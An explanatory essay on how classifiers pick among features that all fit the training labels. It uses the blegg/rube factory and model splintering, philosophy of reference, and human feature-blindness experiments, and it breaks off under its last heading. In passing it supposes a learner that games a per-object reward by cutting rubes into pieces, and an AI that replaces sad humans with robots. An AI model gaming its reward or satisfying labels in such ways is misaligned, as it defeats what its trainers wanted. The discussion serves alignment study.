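# Feature salience during training: which features a classifier learns and which its trainer meant

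## Two kinds of object, one labeller and several matching features

In supervised classification, a form of machine learning, a person gives a program examples with the right answers, and the program finds a rule for answering on new examples. The answers are called labels, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. The rule that training produces is called a classifier. The person who supplies the labels is the supervisor, and the program is the learner.

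A classifier responds to features, which are any properties of an example, such as colour or shape, on which a classification can depend. Several features can match the same labels. Suppose that every cat in the training photographs is black and every dog is white. A classifier that responds only to the animal's colour gets every answer right, and so does one that responds only to the shape of its head. The supervisor may have meant species and never considered colour, but the labels would be the same if the supervisor had meant colour. The two classifiers give different answers when they are shown a white cat.

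For any such classifier, we need to find out which of the matching features it has come to depend on and whether its trainer had that feature in mind. Which feature it depends on is a matter of salience, or how readily a learner picks up a feature. Salience is relative to the learner, so a person sorting photographs and a model trained on the same photographs may pick up different features, and both may miss the one that matters for the job.

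### The factory

The usual example is an imaginary factory that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, invented for a pair of blog posts in February 2008. In *Disguised Queries* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a new worker stands at a conveyor belt with two bins. Susan, the senior sorter, explains that blue egg-shaped objects, called "bleggs", go in one bin and red cubes, called "rubes", go in the other. The worker soon finds that the two kinds differ in other ways. Bleggs are furry, slightly flexible and opaque, while rubes are smooth, hard and slightly translucent. In the dark, almost all bleggs glow faintly and almost no rubes do. Susan also mentions that bleggs contain vanadium ore and rubes contain palladium, both useful to industry.

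A day later, in *Neural Categories*, Yudkowsky (2008) dropped hardness and translucency for simplicity. That left five features, four on the surface and one inside.

| Feature | Rube | Blegg | How a person can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | red | blue | by looking |
| Shape | cube | egg | by looking |
| Texture | smooth | furred | by looking or touching |
| Glow | dark | glows | by looking, with the lights off |
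| Metal | palladium | vanadium | only with a scanner |

In the original story the features match only loosely. Some eggs are purple, for example. About 98% of ordinary bleggs contain vanadium and the other 2% contain palladium, but only 95% of purple bleggs and 92% of hard ones contain vanadium. The argument below needs a stricter factory, in which every red object the learner sees during training is a smooth, dark cube containing palladium, and every blue one is a furred, glowing egg containing vanadium. This report later considers what happens when there are a few exceptions.

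Yudkowsky was writing about words. His worker wants to know what people are really asking when they ask whether an object with mixed features is "a blegg", and the answer depends on what the sorting is for. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, raised the question about machines twelve years later. His *Generalised models*, a short sequence of posts that opens with one on model splintering from August 2020, examines what happens to a goal or a category when the model of the world behind it changes. To explore this, he reused the bleggs and rubes and put a learning program at the belt.

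### One feature for the supervisor, four for the learner

In Armstrong's version, a human supervisor labels every object for the program. Her mental model of the objects includes only their colour, and she calls any red object a rube. The program registers each object's colour, shape, texture and glow. It also receives the label, but it has no access to the supervisor's mental model.

The training environment is the range of situations from which the labelled examples come, which here is the belt as it runs during training, with two kinds of object on it. An informative feature is one that helps predict the label in the training environment, whether or not anyone noticed it. All five features in the table are informative, including the metal. A used feature is one that, if changed, would have changed the supervisor's label. Colour is a used feature because if a rube were painted blue, this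 supervisor would call it a blegg. Texture predicts her labels perfectly, but it is not a used feature, because she would still call a shaved blegg a blegg.

The intended feature is the one the trainer would want the classifier to follow, given the purpose of the sorting. If the factory wants the metal, the intended feature may well be one that the supervisor never uses and cannot see.

Armstrong makes his case using reward functions. A reward function is a rule that scores what a learner does, and training pushes the learner towards high scores. One reward function might count the red objects that the learner has sorted as rubes, and another might count the smooth ones. If a learner sorts a batch of 60 rubes and 40 bleggs without mistakes, both functions give a score of 60, as do the versions that count cubes or dark objects. A supervisor who had written down "count the red ones" would have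 given the same scores for the same batches throughout training as one who had written down "count the cubes".

### Counting the classifiers that fit

How much do the labels leave open? Start with colour and shape alone. Two features with two values each make four kinds of object: red cubes, blue eggs, red eggs and blue cubes. Training shows the red cube, with the label "rube", and the blue egg, with the label "blegg". It shows neither of the other two kinds, and a classifier can put each of them in either bin. That makes four classifiers which fit every label:

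- one that follows colour, so that the red egg is a rube and the blue cube a blegg;
- one that follows shape, so that the red egg is a blegg and the blue cube a rube;
- one that calls an object a rube if it is red or a cube;
- one that calls an object a rube only if it is both.

With four features there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 kinds. A classifier assigns one of two labels to each kind, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible classifiers. Training fixes the labels of two kinds and leaves 14 free, so 2^14 = 16,384 classifiers fit every example the supervisor labelled. In general, with *n* two-valued features that all match in training, 2^(2^*n* − 2) classifiers fit.

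| Features represented | Kinds of object | Kinds seen in training | Classifiers that fit every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Colour, shape | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Colour, shape, texture | 8 | 2 | 64 |
| Colour, shape, texture, glow | 16 | 2 | 16,384 |
| All of these and metal | 32 | 2 | 1,073,741,824 |

The top row shows the supervisor's view. She thinks of the objects only as red or blue, so to her the examples cover every kind of object, and exactly one classifier fits them. Her labels seem complete and clear, so she has no reason to add more. They are ambiguous only to a person or model that represents more features than she does.

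All 14 unseen kinds are conflict cases, examples in which features that agreed in training point to different labels. An object whose colour, shape, texture and glow all point to the same label is by definition an ordinary rube or an ordinary blegg, and training covers both. In eight of the 14, three features point to one label and one points to the other. In the remaining six, the features split two against two, so even a learner that took a majority vote among them could not choose a label.

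Most of the 16,384 classifiers are arbitrary. One of them follows colour everywhere except on red, furred, glowing cubes, and nobody expects a learner to learn it. The count measures how far the labels narrow the options and doesn't predict which classifier a learner will end up with. If a learner ends up with a sensible one, something besides the labels determined that result.

*Neural Categories* illustrates what that something can be with two networks that guess an object's unseen features from the seen ones. In one network, every feature connects directly to every other, which makes ten connections for five features, and a connection grows stronger when its two features often occur together. In the other, each feature connects only to a central unit that stands for "blegg or rube", which makes five connections. Both do well on typical objects. But without extra units, neither can easily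 represent a factory where a sea-blue colour and a spheroid shape each indicate vanadium when found alone, and always indicate palladium when found together. Yudkowsky remarks that each design carries implicit assumptions about how the world is likely to be structured. He considers neither network biologically realistic, though he guesses that the brain is in some sense closer to the one with the central unit. Still, any learner's design makes some of the classifiers that fit the data easy to reach and others hard, before it has seen any labels.

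Even a very strong assumption of this kind leaves a choice. If the learner considers only classifiers that follow one visible feature, four candidates remain, one each for colour, shape, texture and glow. They fit the training data equally well, but any two disagree on half of the 16 kinds.

The count is too low in other respects. With hardness and translucency included, the number of classifiers that fit the training labels has 38 digits. Real inputs have far more features. Even a colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels, with 24 bits per pixel, has 240,000 two-valued ones, and no training set covers more than a tiny fraction of the combinations. The count also assumes that a classifier treats identical objects alike. Without that assumption the possibilities are endless, because "red things are rubes, except the one that arrives at noon next Tuesday" also fits the training labels. Philosophers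 know this difficulty from Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Armstrong runs into the same problem and responds by asking for extensions of the old rule that are simple to state.

### Why more of the same examples do not help

Once there is one example of each kind, collecting more ordinary examples does not reduce the number of classifiers that fit the data. The thousandth red, smooth, dark cube labelled "rube" excludes exactly the classifiers that the first one excluded. After the first two examples, 16,384 classifiers fit, and the same number still fit after two million ordinary examples.

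Testing on fresh examples fails for the same reason. The usual check on a classifier is to hold back some of the labelled data during training and then test the classifier on it. If the held-back examples come off the same belt, all 16,384 classifiers score 100%. That score accurately estimates performance in the training environment, but the classifiers differ only outside it.

Suppose the belt is not perfectly strict, and one object in 10,000 is mixed. A sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including a mixed object, and a sample of 30,000 has about a 95% chance. More data then helps in principle, but slowly, and only if the learner doesn't dismiss the exception. A single odd object among 30,000 hardly affects the average error, so a method that tolerates a few mistakes can treat it as noise. People do much the same. When the worker in *Disguised Queries* brings Susan the purple egg,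 she tells him to expect a few colour defects and to put it in the blegg bin. *Neural Categories* asks whether a sorter would notice if sea-blue objects never glowed, and guesses that most would not if those objects were scattered among a hundred others.

An example of a different kind does help. One label on one conflict case halves the number of classifiers that fit, from 16,384 to 8,192, and fourteen such labels, one for each unseen kind, would leave a single classifier. If the learner may assume that the supervisor follows one visible feature, two objects chosen so that their features disagree are enough, where two million objects whose features agreed were not. Suppose the learner shows her a red cube that is furred and glows. If she calls it a rube, she is going by colour or shape; if she calls it a blegg, she is going by texture or glow. The learner then shows her a red egg that is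 smooth and glows. This time "rube" means colour or texture, and "blegg" means shape or glow, so the two answers together identify one feature.

The procedure finds only the feature that the supervisor uses. Armstrong's supervisor will call both objects rubes without hesitation, and the learner will correctly conclude that she sorts by colour, but that doesn't establish whether colour was the point of the exercise. The procedure also requires someone who knows which features might indicate different labels and can produce, or at least describe, an object in which they do.

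### Who could have seen the feature

That last requirement is easy to meet for some features and impossible for others, depending on who could represent the feature during training.

Shape is the easy case because the supervisor can see it, even though she sorts by colour. If the learner holds up a red egg, she can see what is odd about it and decide how to classify it. She knows what she is deciding, even if she finds the decision hard or discovers that she has no settled view.

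Suppose the factory never switches off its lamps. The glow is then an imperceptible feature, which means it is present in the learner's data but the supervisor cannot perceive it. A sensitive camera registers it on every blegg. If the learner shows the supervisor a red, smooth cube that glows, she sees an ordinary rube and labels it as one. Her label is evidence against any classifier that goes by glow. But she didn't know there was a decision to make, so if glow turned out to matter for the factory's purposes, her label would not be evidence that she had considered it. To consult her properly, the learner would have to explain the glow in terms she understands.

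The metal differs from both because, during training, the supervisor does not think about it and the learner has no sensor for it. It becomes a feature later, when somebody installs a scanner or reads up on the objects. In Armstrong's example, every rube in training happened to contain palladium and every blegg vanadium, but the wider environment has plenty of rubes with vanadium and bleggs with palladium. No one could have asked the supervisor about those objects during training. Armstrong calls the move to the richer model a refinement, and uses "splintering" for cases where a label that was clear in the old model has several conflicting natural extensions in the new one.

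In the last row of the table, the scanner adds metal as a feature, which makes 32 kinds of object, and training still covers only two. One of the other 30 is a red, smooth, dark cube with vanadium inside, which looks exactly like every rube the supervisor labelled. It was an ordinary rube before the scanner was added, but is now a conflict case. The labels fit 2^30 classifiers, a little over a billion. Only 16,384 of these, or one in 65,536, ignore the metal, and the labels don't favour them over the rest.

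## What it means to say a trainer intended a feature

The labels don't settle which bin should take the red, smooth, dark cube with vanadium inside, so the obvious next step is to ask what the trainer intended. That can mean how the supervisor was telling the objects apart, everything the objects had in common, or why anyone wanted them sorted, and where the cube goes can depend on which is meant.

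### Three definitions

A feature is informative if learning its value changes the probability of the label for an object drawn at random from the training environment. In a batch of 60 rubes and 40 bleggs, the probability that a random object is a rube is 0.6. Learning that the object is smooth raises the probability to 1, so texture is informative. The definition applies to each feature separately. In the strict factory, colour and texture each add nothing once the learner knows the other. A definition based on what each feature adds to all the others would make every feature there uninformative.

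A feature is used if there is some object for which changing that feature, and nothing else, would change the supervisor's label. That object may have to be an unusual one. Suppose a supervisor labels objects by the majority of their colour, shape and texture. If someone paints one of her ordinary rubes blue, she still calls it a rube, because it is still a smooth cube. Changing only its shape or only its texture doesn't change her label either, so a test on ordinary objects would find that she uses none of the three features. But painting a furry red cube blue changes her label from "rube" to "blegg".

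A trainer intends a feature if, knowing how the objects differ and what the sorting is for, they would want the classifier to follow that feature when it conflicts with others. The trainer may be a different person from the supervisor, as when a factory manager decides what the sorting is for and an employee supplies the labels.

A learner can identify the informative features from the labelled data alone. Finding the used features requires altering objects and showing them to the supervisor. The intended feature depends on the trainer's reasons, and labelled objects are at best indirect evidence of those reasons.

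The definitions can differ on which features a trainer intended. Suppose the manager sells the metal and the supervisor sorts by colour. The supervisor also has a habit from an old job of putting anything with a chalk mark in the blegg bin. No object in training had a chalk mark, and every object was stock waiting for processing.

| Feature | Informative | Used | Intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | yes | yes | no |
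| Texture | yes | no | no |
| Metal | yes | no | yes |
| Chalk mark | no | yes | no |
| Being stock | no | no | yes |

Each pair of columns differs in both directions. The last row comes from a reader's comment on Armstrong's post about model splintering. The reader imagined that the manager keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case on the factory floor to show visitors. The displayed rube has every feature of a rube, including palladium, but a sorting machine should leave it where it is. The machine could not have learned this in training, because no training object was an exhibit.

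### Following the feature the supervisor used

One view is that the classifier should go by whatever the supervisor went by. The argument for it runs:

- the labels are the learner's instructions;
- the way the supervisor applied the words "rube" and "blegg" fixes what those instructions meant;
- so a new object should go where she would have put it, going by the same feature.

This has the advantage of being testable, since a few well-chosen conflict cases reveal what she uses. (Which features people do use when they label is an empirical matter.)

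One can object to the claim that the labels are the instructions, because labels are only part of what a trainer communicates, and often a convenient part. In *Disguised Queries*, the worker gets Susan's definition in the orientation lecture, but learns what might be at stake only after asking why there are two bins. A defender of the claim can reply that the learning program has no Susan to question, so anything beyond the labels is guesswork. That is a fair point about the program's evidence, but the manager may still have wanted something other than colour, even if the program has no way to find that out.

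Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises an objection to the claim that the supervisor's way of applying her words fixes their meaning. Her dispositions to use a word include dispositions to make mistakes. If she would call some eggs red under an orange lamp, the claim implies that those eggs are rubes. The natural reply is to count only the labels she would give in good light, when rested and paying attention. But it is hard to say where the corrections should stop. If we can improve her lighting, we could also let her read the scanner, and she might then stop using colour altogether. A defender needs a reason to allow the first correction and not the second, and the obvious place to look for one is the purpose of the sorting.

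The conclusion can also fail when both premises hold. Suppose the supervisor's words meant "red" and "blue", and she chose colour because it was quick. The manager might still want a machine with better sensors to do better than the supervisor did. A defender of the conclusion can answer that people are entitled to have their instructions followed as given, and that a machine which improves on them without asking is a worse machine. This seems right when the supervisor has authority over the goal, but it has less force when she was only pursuing someone else's goal.

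### Keeping every feature that marked the category

A category name is useful because it supports guesses about many features at once, and a rule that keeps only one feature discards the others. Yudkowsky describes an object that looks like an ordinary blegg but contains palladium. It goes in the rube bin, but anyone who has to guess whether it glows should guess that it does, because bleggs with palladium glow about as often as bleggs with vanadium.

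The cautious view adds that trainers take a great deal for granted. Armstrong imagines an AI system that learns to tell happy humans from sad ones and ends up replacing people with humanoid robots. Everyone in its training data was human, so the labels gave it no evidence that being human mattered. Words can rest on similar assumptions, as *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts 2019) shows with an example from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy. People could once assume that the same woman produced the ovum, carried the foetus and (adoption and step-parents aside) raised the child, so "mother" covered all three roles without anyone having to choose between them. On the cautious view, a classifier should protect such assumptions by calling an object a rube only if it has everything the training rubes had in common.

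The features that a set of training examples shares can't be listed until someone decides how to divide the examples into parts. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Armstrong describes images in which a handwritten zero sits above another zero, or a one above another one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could just as well use the upper left curve of the zero or any of hundreds of other pieces. Armstrong suggests using unlabelled data to choose the parts. If the program is given many images with a zero above a one, it can treat the two digits as parts because they vary separately. If it is given images in which half of one digit has changed, the useful parts are different. This narrows the list of features, though it cannot show which of them the trainer cared about.

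The claim that trainers take shared features for granted also covers features they didn't mean to require. Every rube in training went down the belt before a certain date and in one building, for example. Armstrong raises this problem for his own proposal, a reward that penalises departures from the features of the training environment. If time is one of those features, the rule breaks down as soon as the system has to act after training. He fixes this by letting chosen features, such as the date, vary freely. That works, but whoever chooses the features must already have some idea of what the sorting is for.

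Even with an agreed list of features, requiring an object to have all of them leaves most objects unlabelled. The same rule has to apply to bleggs, so every conflict case is neither a rube nor a blegg, and the factory has only two bins. A defender can reply that an object should go unlabelled when the existing labels don't settle how to classify it. This is a good reply, but it means the view can only identify when the trainer's intention is in doubt, not explain what the intention was.

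### Following the purpose of the sorting

If the factory wants the metal, colour matters only as a clue to which metal an object contains. A machine that puts a red cube with vanadium in the palladium bin has sorted by colour rather than by the metal the factory wants. The argument for following the purpose assumes that people sort for a reason, that they would put that reason ahead of their usual method when the two conflict, and that the reason determines a feature for the classifier to follow.

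Some sorters would struggle to give a reason for sorting. When the new worker asks Susan why bleggs and rubes need sorting, she answers that otherwise they would be all mixed up, and that nobody pays people to sit around and not sort them. Some purposes also concern only surface features, as when a decorator buys red cubes for their colour. One can reply that colour is then the purpose, which is true of the decorator. But this reply helps only if we can find out the purpose independently of what the supervisor goes by. If we count whatever she goes by as her purpose, this view is the same as the first.

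People might not always side with the reason over the rule. A rough rule can be worth keeping when everyone knows that it is rough. At Yudkowsky's original rate of exceptions, scanning 1,000 ordinary bleggs would find about 20 in the wrong bin, and the scans might cost more than the metal is worth. A buyer and a seller may also prefer a rule that both can check by looking. Someone who defends going by the purpose will say that these considerations are part of it, and that a full account of what the manager wants would include them. I think that is right, but a machine that has to guess the purpose from outside may miss them, and would then do worse than one that simply sorted by colour.

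The palladium blegg is again a problem, this time for the assumption that the reason picks out one feature. Someone who wants the metal should treat it as a rube, and someone who wants to know whether it will glow should treat it as a blegg. Yudkowsky concludes that "Is this object a blegg?" can stand in for different questions on different occasions. For a machine that fills one bin, it may be enough to ask what the bin is for. The intended feature is harder to identify for a labelled data set, because others may later use the data for purposes the labellers never heard of.

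### Three hard objects

The three views disagree about each of the following objects, if the supervisor goes by colour and the factory sells the metal.

| Object | Follow the used feature | Keep every feature | Follow the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, smooth, dark cube containing vanadium | rube | neither | vanadium bin, with the bleggs |
| Rube painted blue | blegg | neither | palladium bin, with the rubes |
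| Rube in the display case | rube | rube, unless its location counts | leave it alone |

The correct way to sort a red cube containing vanadium depends on the factory's business. If the factory sold ornaments, sorting by purpose would place the cube with the rubes, as the supervisor does.

Armstrong's supervisor calls the painted rube a blegg. A supervisor who had watched someone paint it would probably call it a rube painted blue. The supervisor's label depends on what she knows about the object's history as well as on how it looks now, so a claim about which feature she uses is incomplete unless it specifies what she knew when she answered.

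The rube in the display case is a problem for every account of what the trainer intended. Its colour, its metal and the full list of rube features all mark it as a rube, so a machine that sorts by metal will take it out of the case and process it. The trainer's purpose gives the right answer only if we describe it more fully, as getting the palladium out of the stock. Lon Fuller used a similar example against the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in 1958. Hart had discussed a rule against vehicles in a park, and Fuller asked about a working military truck that local people wanted to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. It is far from clear that the rule should keep the truck out, even though it is plainly a vehicle.

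The reader who proposed the display case was questioning Armstrong's preference for extensions that are simple to state. "All rubes except that one" is the correct rule here, even though the exception looks arbitrary. Armstrong has a partial answer, since "rubes in stock" is simple enough for a machine that represents the difference between stock and exhibits. A machine without that distinction can't state the rule simply and gets no signal that it needs to. A program that only names objects is right to call the exhibit a rube, but a machine makes a mistake if it treats that name as sufficient reason to move the exhibit.

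### What past labels cannot settle

Philosophers of language have asked whether a person's past use of a word settles how it applies to new things. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". The linguist then tests the translation by asking "gavagai?" in other situations and noting whether the speaker agrees. But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached parts of a rabbit and brief stages in a rabbit's life, so the speaker would agree in the same situations if the word meant either of those. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at the rabbit also points at its parts and at a stage of its life. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but first needs a translation of "same", and can adjust that translation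 to fit any of the candidates. Quine concluded that there is no further fact about which translation is correct.

Colour and texture are unlike rabbits and rabbit parts, because someone can make a red cube with fur and ask the supervisor about it. So Quine's argument does not show that her choice between colour and texture is indeterminate. It bears more on what counts as one object, which her labels take for granted. Three straight cuts turn a rube into eight smaller red cubes. A learner that scores a point for each rube in the bin could gain seven points by cutting one up, and no label on a whole cube rules this out. Unlike Quine's linguist, people in the factory share a language, so they can also ask what counts as one rube.

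Goodman's "grue", from *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), concerns the step from past cases to future ones. Every emerald examined before the chosen date was both green and grue, so those observations do not favour "all emeralds are green" over "all emeralds are grue". Goodman argued that the date in its definition does not set "grue" apart from "green". He introduced "bleen", which swaps the two colours, and someone who starts with "grue" and "bleen" needs a date to define "green". He proposed that we extend "green" rather than "grue" to new cases because "green" is entrenched, meaning that people have long used it to make predictions.

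This explains how the supervisor can intend something without having considered the alternatives. She never thought about a rule that switches from red to blue next Tuesday, and a machine that followed one would baffle her. She and the machine's designers share a vocabulary in which such a rule is bizarre. That vocabulary doesn't settle the choice between colour and shape, however, because "red" and "cube" are both thoroughly entrenched.

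### Intending something nobody has seen

Hilary Putnam's "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975) gives a reason to think the supervisor could have meant the metal before anyone owned a scanner. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a different compound, XYZ, that looks and tastes like water. In 1750 no one on either planet could tell the two liquids apart. A speaker on Earth and his double on Twin Earth had the same thoughts and experiences, yet Putnam argued that "water" already referred to H2O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. On his account, people use such a word for whatever shares the underlying nature of the samples around them, even if they don't know what that nature is.

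A supervisor might use "rube" in this way. If she means "the same kind of thing as these", and the palladium is what makes them a kind, then the red cube with vanadium was never a rube, even though she would have labelled it as one. This removes the objection that nobody can intend a feature nobody has represented, which helps the view that classifiers should follow the purpose.

It does not show that she did intend the metal. The training rubes may share several hidden properties, such as the mine they came from, and "the same kind of thing" doesn't choose among them. Putnam himself said that the importance of a property depends on people's interests, though he thought the important ones are normally structural, about what a thing is made of. Shapiro and Roberts resist giving scientific interests that priority. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce and a biologist groups them with oranges,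 and neither is mistaken. Shapiro and Roberts also ask how we can tell that a word is supposed to name a natural kind, and who has to intend that it does. In the factory, the answer might be different for the manager, who sells palladium, and the supervisor, who has never heard of it.

### Cases that nobody had decided

Putnam's argument extends intention beyond what people can observe. In the 1945 paper "Verifiability", Friedrich Waismann argued that our concepts don't settle every possible case, a feature he called "open texture". He asked whether a creature that seemed in every way to be a cat, but later grew to a gigantic size or came back to life after dying, would be a cat with extraordinary powers or a new species. As Shapiro and Roberts define it, a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the word nor the facts about the world determine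 whether the word applies.

Waismann distinguished this from vagueness. A purple object is a vague case between red and blue, and the factory can deal with it by choosing a cut-off on the colour scale. A red cube that glows is odd in a way that the definition never covered and that no such cut-off would settle, and nobody can write rules in advance for every oddity of this kind. Waismann thought this held even for gold, since a substance might pass every chemical test for gold and yet give off a new kind of radiation. Many philosophers now disagree about words like "gold", because they think science will discover where the boundary lies. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics, but note that this can work only in worlds sufficiently like ours.

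They also distinguish precise words from clear ones, which suits trainers well. A word is precise if it is settled in every possible situation whether the word applies, and almost no ordinary word is. It is clear if people can apply it in the situations they normally meet. The supervisor's "rube" is clear on the training belt and imprecise beyond it, and this is not a mistake on her part. When an unexpected case arrives, people can decide it one way or the other, let the word take on two senses, or coin new words, as they did with "gestational mother". Open texture shows that some cases could be undecided, but not that any particular case is, or that every answer is equally good.

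Mark Wilson's "Predicate Meets Property" (1982) contains a story in which speakers meet an undecided case. In Jackman's version (*We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, 1999), Edwin belongs to a group of "Druids" on an isolated island where birds are the only things that fly. The Druids have a word, "ave", and believe that all aves are alive and that only aves can fly. If Edwin first sees an aeroplane in the air, he calls it an ave. When it lands, he concludes that some aves are not alive, and thinks he meant "flying thing" all along. If he first sees the aeroplane on the ground, he decides that it is not an ave. When it takes off, he concludes that other things can fly, and thinks he meant "bird" all along. Edwin does not feel in either case that he has changed the word's meaning.

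Jackman (2020), in *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use*, counts Wilson among those who hold that earlier speakers meant something indeterminate. Jackman instead defends temporal externalism, the view that later use helps to fix what people meant earlier. In his example, platinum passed the standard tests for gold before modern chemistry, but it was scarce. Had the large South African deposits come into circulation earlier, people might now regard gold and platinum as two types of gold, as they regard nephrite and jadeite as two types of jade. We would then say that people in the seventeenth century had been talking about both metals.

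Jackman holds that what someone meant can depend on events after they spoke, which many people find hard to accept. He replies that the dependence is not causal. A claim made in 1995 that Bill Clinton would win re-election was true because of what happened in 1996, and nobody thinks the election changed anything in 1995. *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice* also limits the view to changes in use that people make for epistemic rather than pragmatic reasons. If the factory stopped selling metal and began selling night lights, sorting by glow would presumably be a new policy rather than a discovery about the old one.

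A trainer doesn't have to settle this dispute. On either view, nothing that existed during training determined the answer, so no learner could have learned it by asking the supervisor questions, however good. The story also gives us reason to doubt a trainer's memory of what he intended, because Edwin is sure of what he always meant but would have been just as sure of the opposite if the aeroplane had been parked.

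### Poorly conveyed or never settled

When a classifier seems to have missed its trainer's intention, the trainer may have expressed a real preference in too little detail, or the preference itself may be underdefined. Armstrong distinguishes these two kinds of preference. More feedback from people solves the first problem but can't solve the second by itself, because people don't yet have an answer to give and someone has to find a way to resolve the ambiguity. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* argues that Waismann fails to draw a related distinction satisfactorily, between semantic points (what a word means) and epistemic ones (what we can know).

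The manager who sells palladium has a settled intention about the red cube with vanadium. The supervisor's labels failed to convey it, and asking the manager one question would have fixed that. But if the factory had always sold rubes whole, both to buyers who liked the colour and to buyers who melted them down, and nobody had ever had to choose between them, the manager's answer about the same cube would be a new decision, possibly a good one, rather than a report of something that was already true in training.

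The two kinds of answer can sound the same from outside, but the druid example suggests one way to tell them apart by varying the order in which people learn the facts. One manager could see the red cube first and the scanner reading afterwards, while another sees the reading first. If both put the cube in the same bin, that is some evidence of a settled intention. If each sticks with whatever they saw first, there was probably no settled intention. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, since two people may share a bias that has nothing to do with the purpose.

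An unsettled concept may also have more than one good successor. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong says that the old idea of temperature has at least two, the quantity that physicists define using energy and entropy and the feeling of being hot or cold. He also thinks that an extension can succeed even when it goes against the original intention. For example, he calls the line from "all men are created equal" to votes for women relatively straight, though it seems to contradict what the writers intended. If he is right, a classifier could extend a category well without recovering anybody's intention, and we would need some other standard for judging it.

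A trainer whose intention is unsettled for some cases can still rule out others. Armstrong doubts there is an answer yet to whether someone with no continuity of experience could be happy, but he is confident that statues of happy people should not count. Similarly, a manager who has never decided how to classify red cubes with vanadium can still rule out a photograph of a rube.

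## Which features people use when they label examples

People who label examples use some features and ignore others. To find out which features a labeller uses, a researcher can show her objects altered so that their features suggest different labels, ask her what she went by, or fit a statistical model to her past choices. Altered objects give the most direct answer, but they are hard to produce for large sets of labels, so most claims about large sets rely on labellers' own accounts or fitted models.

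### Sorting objects whose features disagree

In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) taught people to sort unfamiliar objects into five categories. Each object was an image of 30 to 55 coloured patches, grouped into five straight segments that together looked like one solid figure. Each category had its own shape, set by the arrangement of the segments, and a second feature that identified it just as well. Everything else about the patches varied at random within limits, so only these two features identified the category.

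The second feature was different in each of four experiments:

- a patch of a particular colour at a particular place in the figure;
- the colour of one segment;
- the average size of the patches;
- the colour of the whole figure.

Each experiment had 25 online participants. In training, an image appeared for one second, the participant chose a category, and the program gave the correct answer. After every 60 training images, participants categorized 40 test images without feedback, ten in each of four conditions. "Both" images paired shape and the second feature as in training. "Conflict" images had the shape of one category and the second feature of another. "Shape only" images had a category's shape and an uninformative value of the second feature, and "non-shape only" images had the second feature but scattered the segments at random. In the first three conditions, an answer counted as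 correct if it matched the shape. Random guessing would give 20% accuracy.

The pattern across the four conditions reveals what a participant has learned.

| Participant goes by | Both | Conflict | Shape only | Non-shape only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | high | high | high | low |
| The second feature | high | low | low | high |
| Both features | high | medium | high | high |
| Neither | low | low | low | low |

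Mean accuracy in the "both" condition ranged from 70% (patch location) to 89% (overall colour). When the second feature was patch location, segment colour or patch size, people followed the shape in the conflict condition too. With these three features, they scored between 20% and 24% on non-shape images, no better than guessing, even though they had seen the second feature on all 300 training images.

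Malhotra and colleagues then trained new groups of 25 people on images in which the second feature always matched the category but shape matched it only 80% of the time. Accuracy on non-shape images stayed between 18% and 24% for the same three features.

Overall colour gave a different result. Twelve people went by shape and 13 by colour, and almost nobody used both, although the average scores looked like those of someone who uses both a little. When shape became less reliable, seven people went by shape and 18 by colour. Averaging labels from many people can therefore hide the strategies that individuals used.

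In a follow-up experiment, the researchers removed shape to test whether it had kept people from learning the other features. Four groups of ten people trained on 500 images with scattered segments, where a single feature identified the category. Test accuracy was 98.67% for overall colour, 52.40% for patch size, 21.47% for segment colour and 17.47% for patch location. In a second follow-up, the researchers told three more groups of ten which feature to look for, showed them examples, displayed each image for three seconds and offered a larger bonus. People still did no better than chance with segment colour and patch location.

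Poor eyesight doesn't explain this, because people in a pilot study could remember and point to the position of a single patch quite accurately. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that the limit is memory. To learn which segment colour matters, a person has to hold five colours in mind and compare them with the colours in earlier images from the same category. The groups of ten are small, and longer practice might have helped some people, at least with patch size. But the result adds a case that the factory example lacks, in which a supervisor can see the right feature and knows it is right, but still can't sort by it at working speed.

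These participants were learning categories, whereas a supervisor already knows hers. But she had to learn them too, often from someone else's examples, as the new worker learned from Susan's.

### An ideal learner and some older networks

Would a learner without human habits have used both features? Malhotra and colleagues built one that counts how often each feature value occurs in each category and combines the counts by Bayes' rule, with no preference among features at the start. Its estimate of how likely a value is within a category is

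(times seen in the category + 1) / (images seen in the category + number of possible values).

In an example where the second feature is overall colour, there are five possible shapes and five possible colours, and the learner has seen 60 images of each category. It gives a category's usual colour a probability of 61/65 and each other colour 1/65, and it does the same for shape. A conflict image with the shape of category 1 and the colour of category 2 scores 61/65 × 1/65 for both categories, so each has a probability of just under one half. The ideal learner behaved this way in three of the four experiments. In the experiment with patch location, it favoured the second feature, because the blank spots where other categories have their patches are also evidence.

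The researchers also trained convolutional neural networks, the standard image classifiers of the 2010s, though newer models may prefer different features. The networks favoured the second feature even when shape was an equally good guide, and relied on it almost exclusively once shape was right only 80% of the time. Training them first on pictures designed to encourage the use of shape did not prevent this, even when the researchers froze 49 of the network's 50 layers. A person and one of these networks could therefore give every training image the same label, even though the person used the outline and the network used a single patch.

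### Why people settle on one feature

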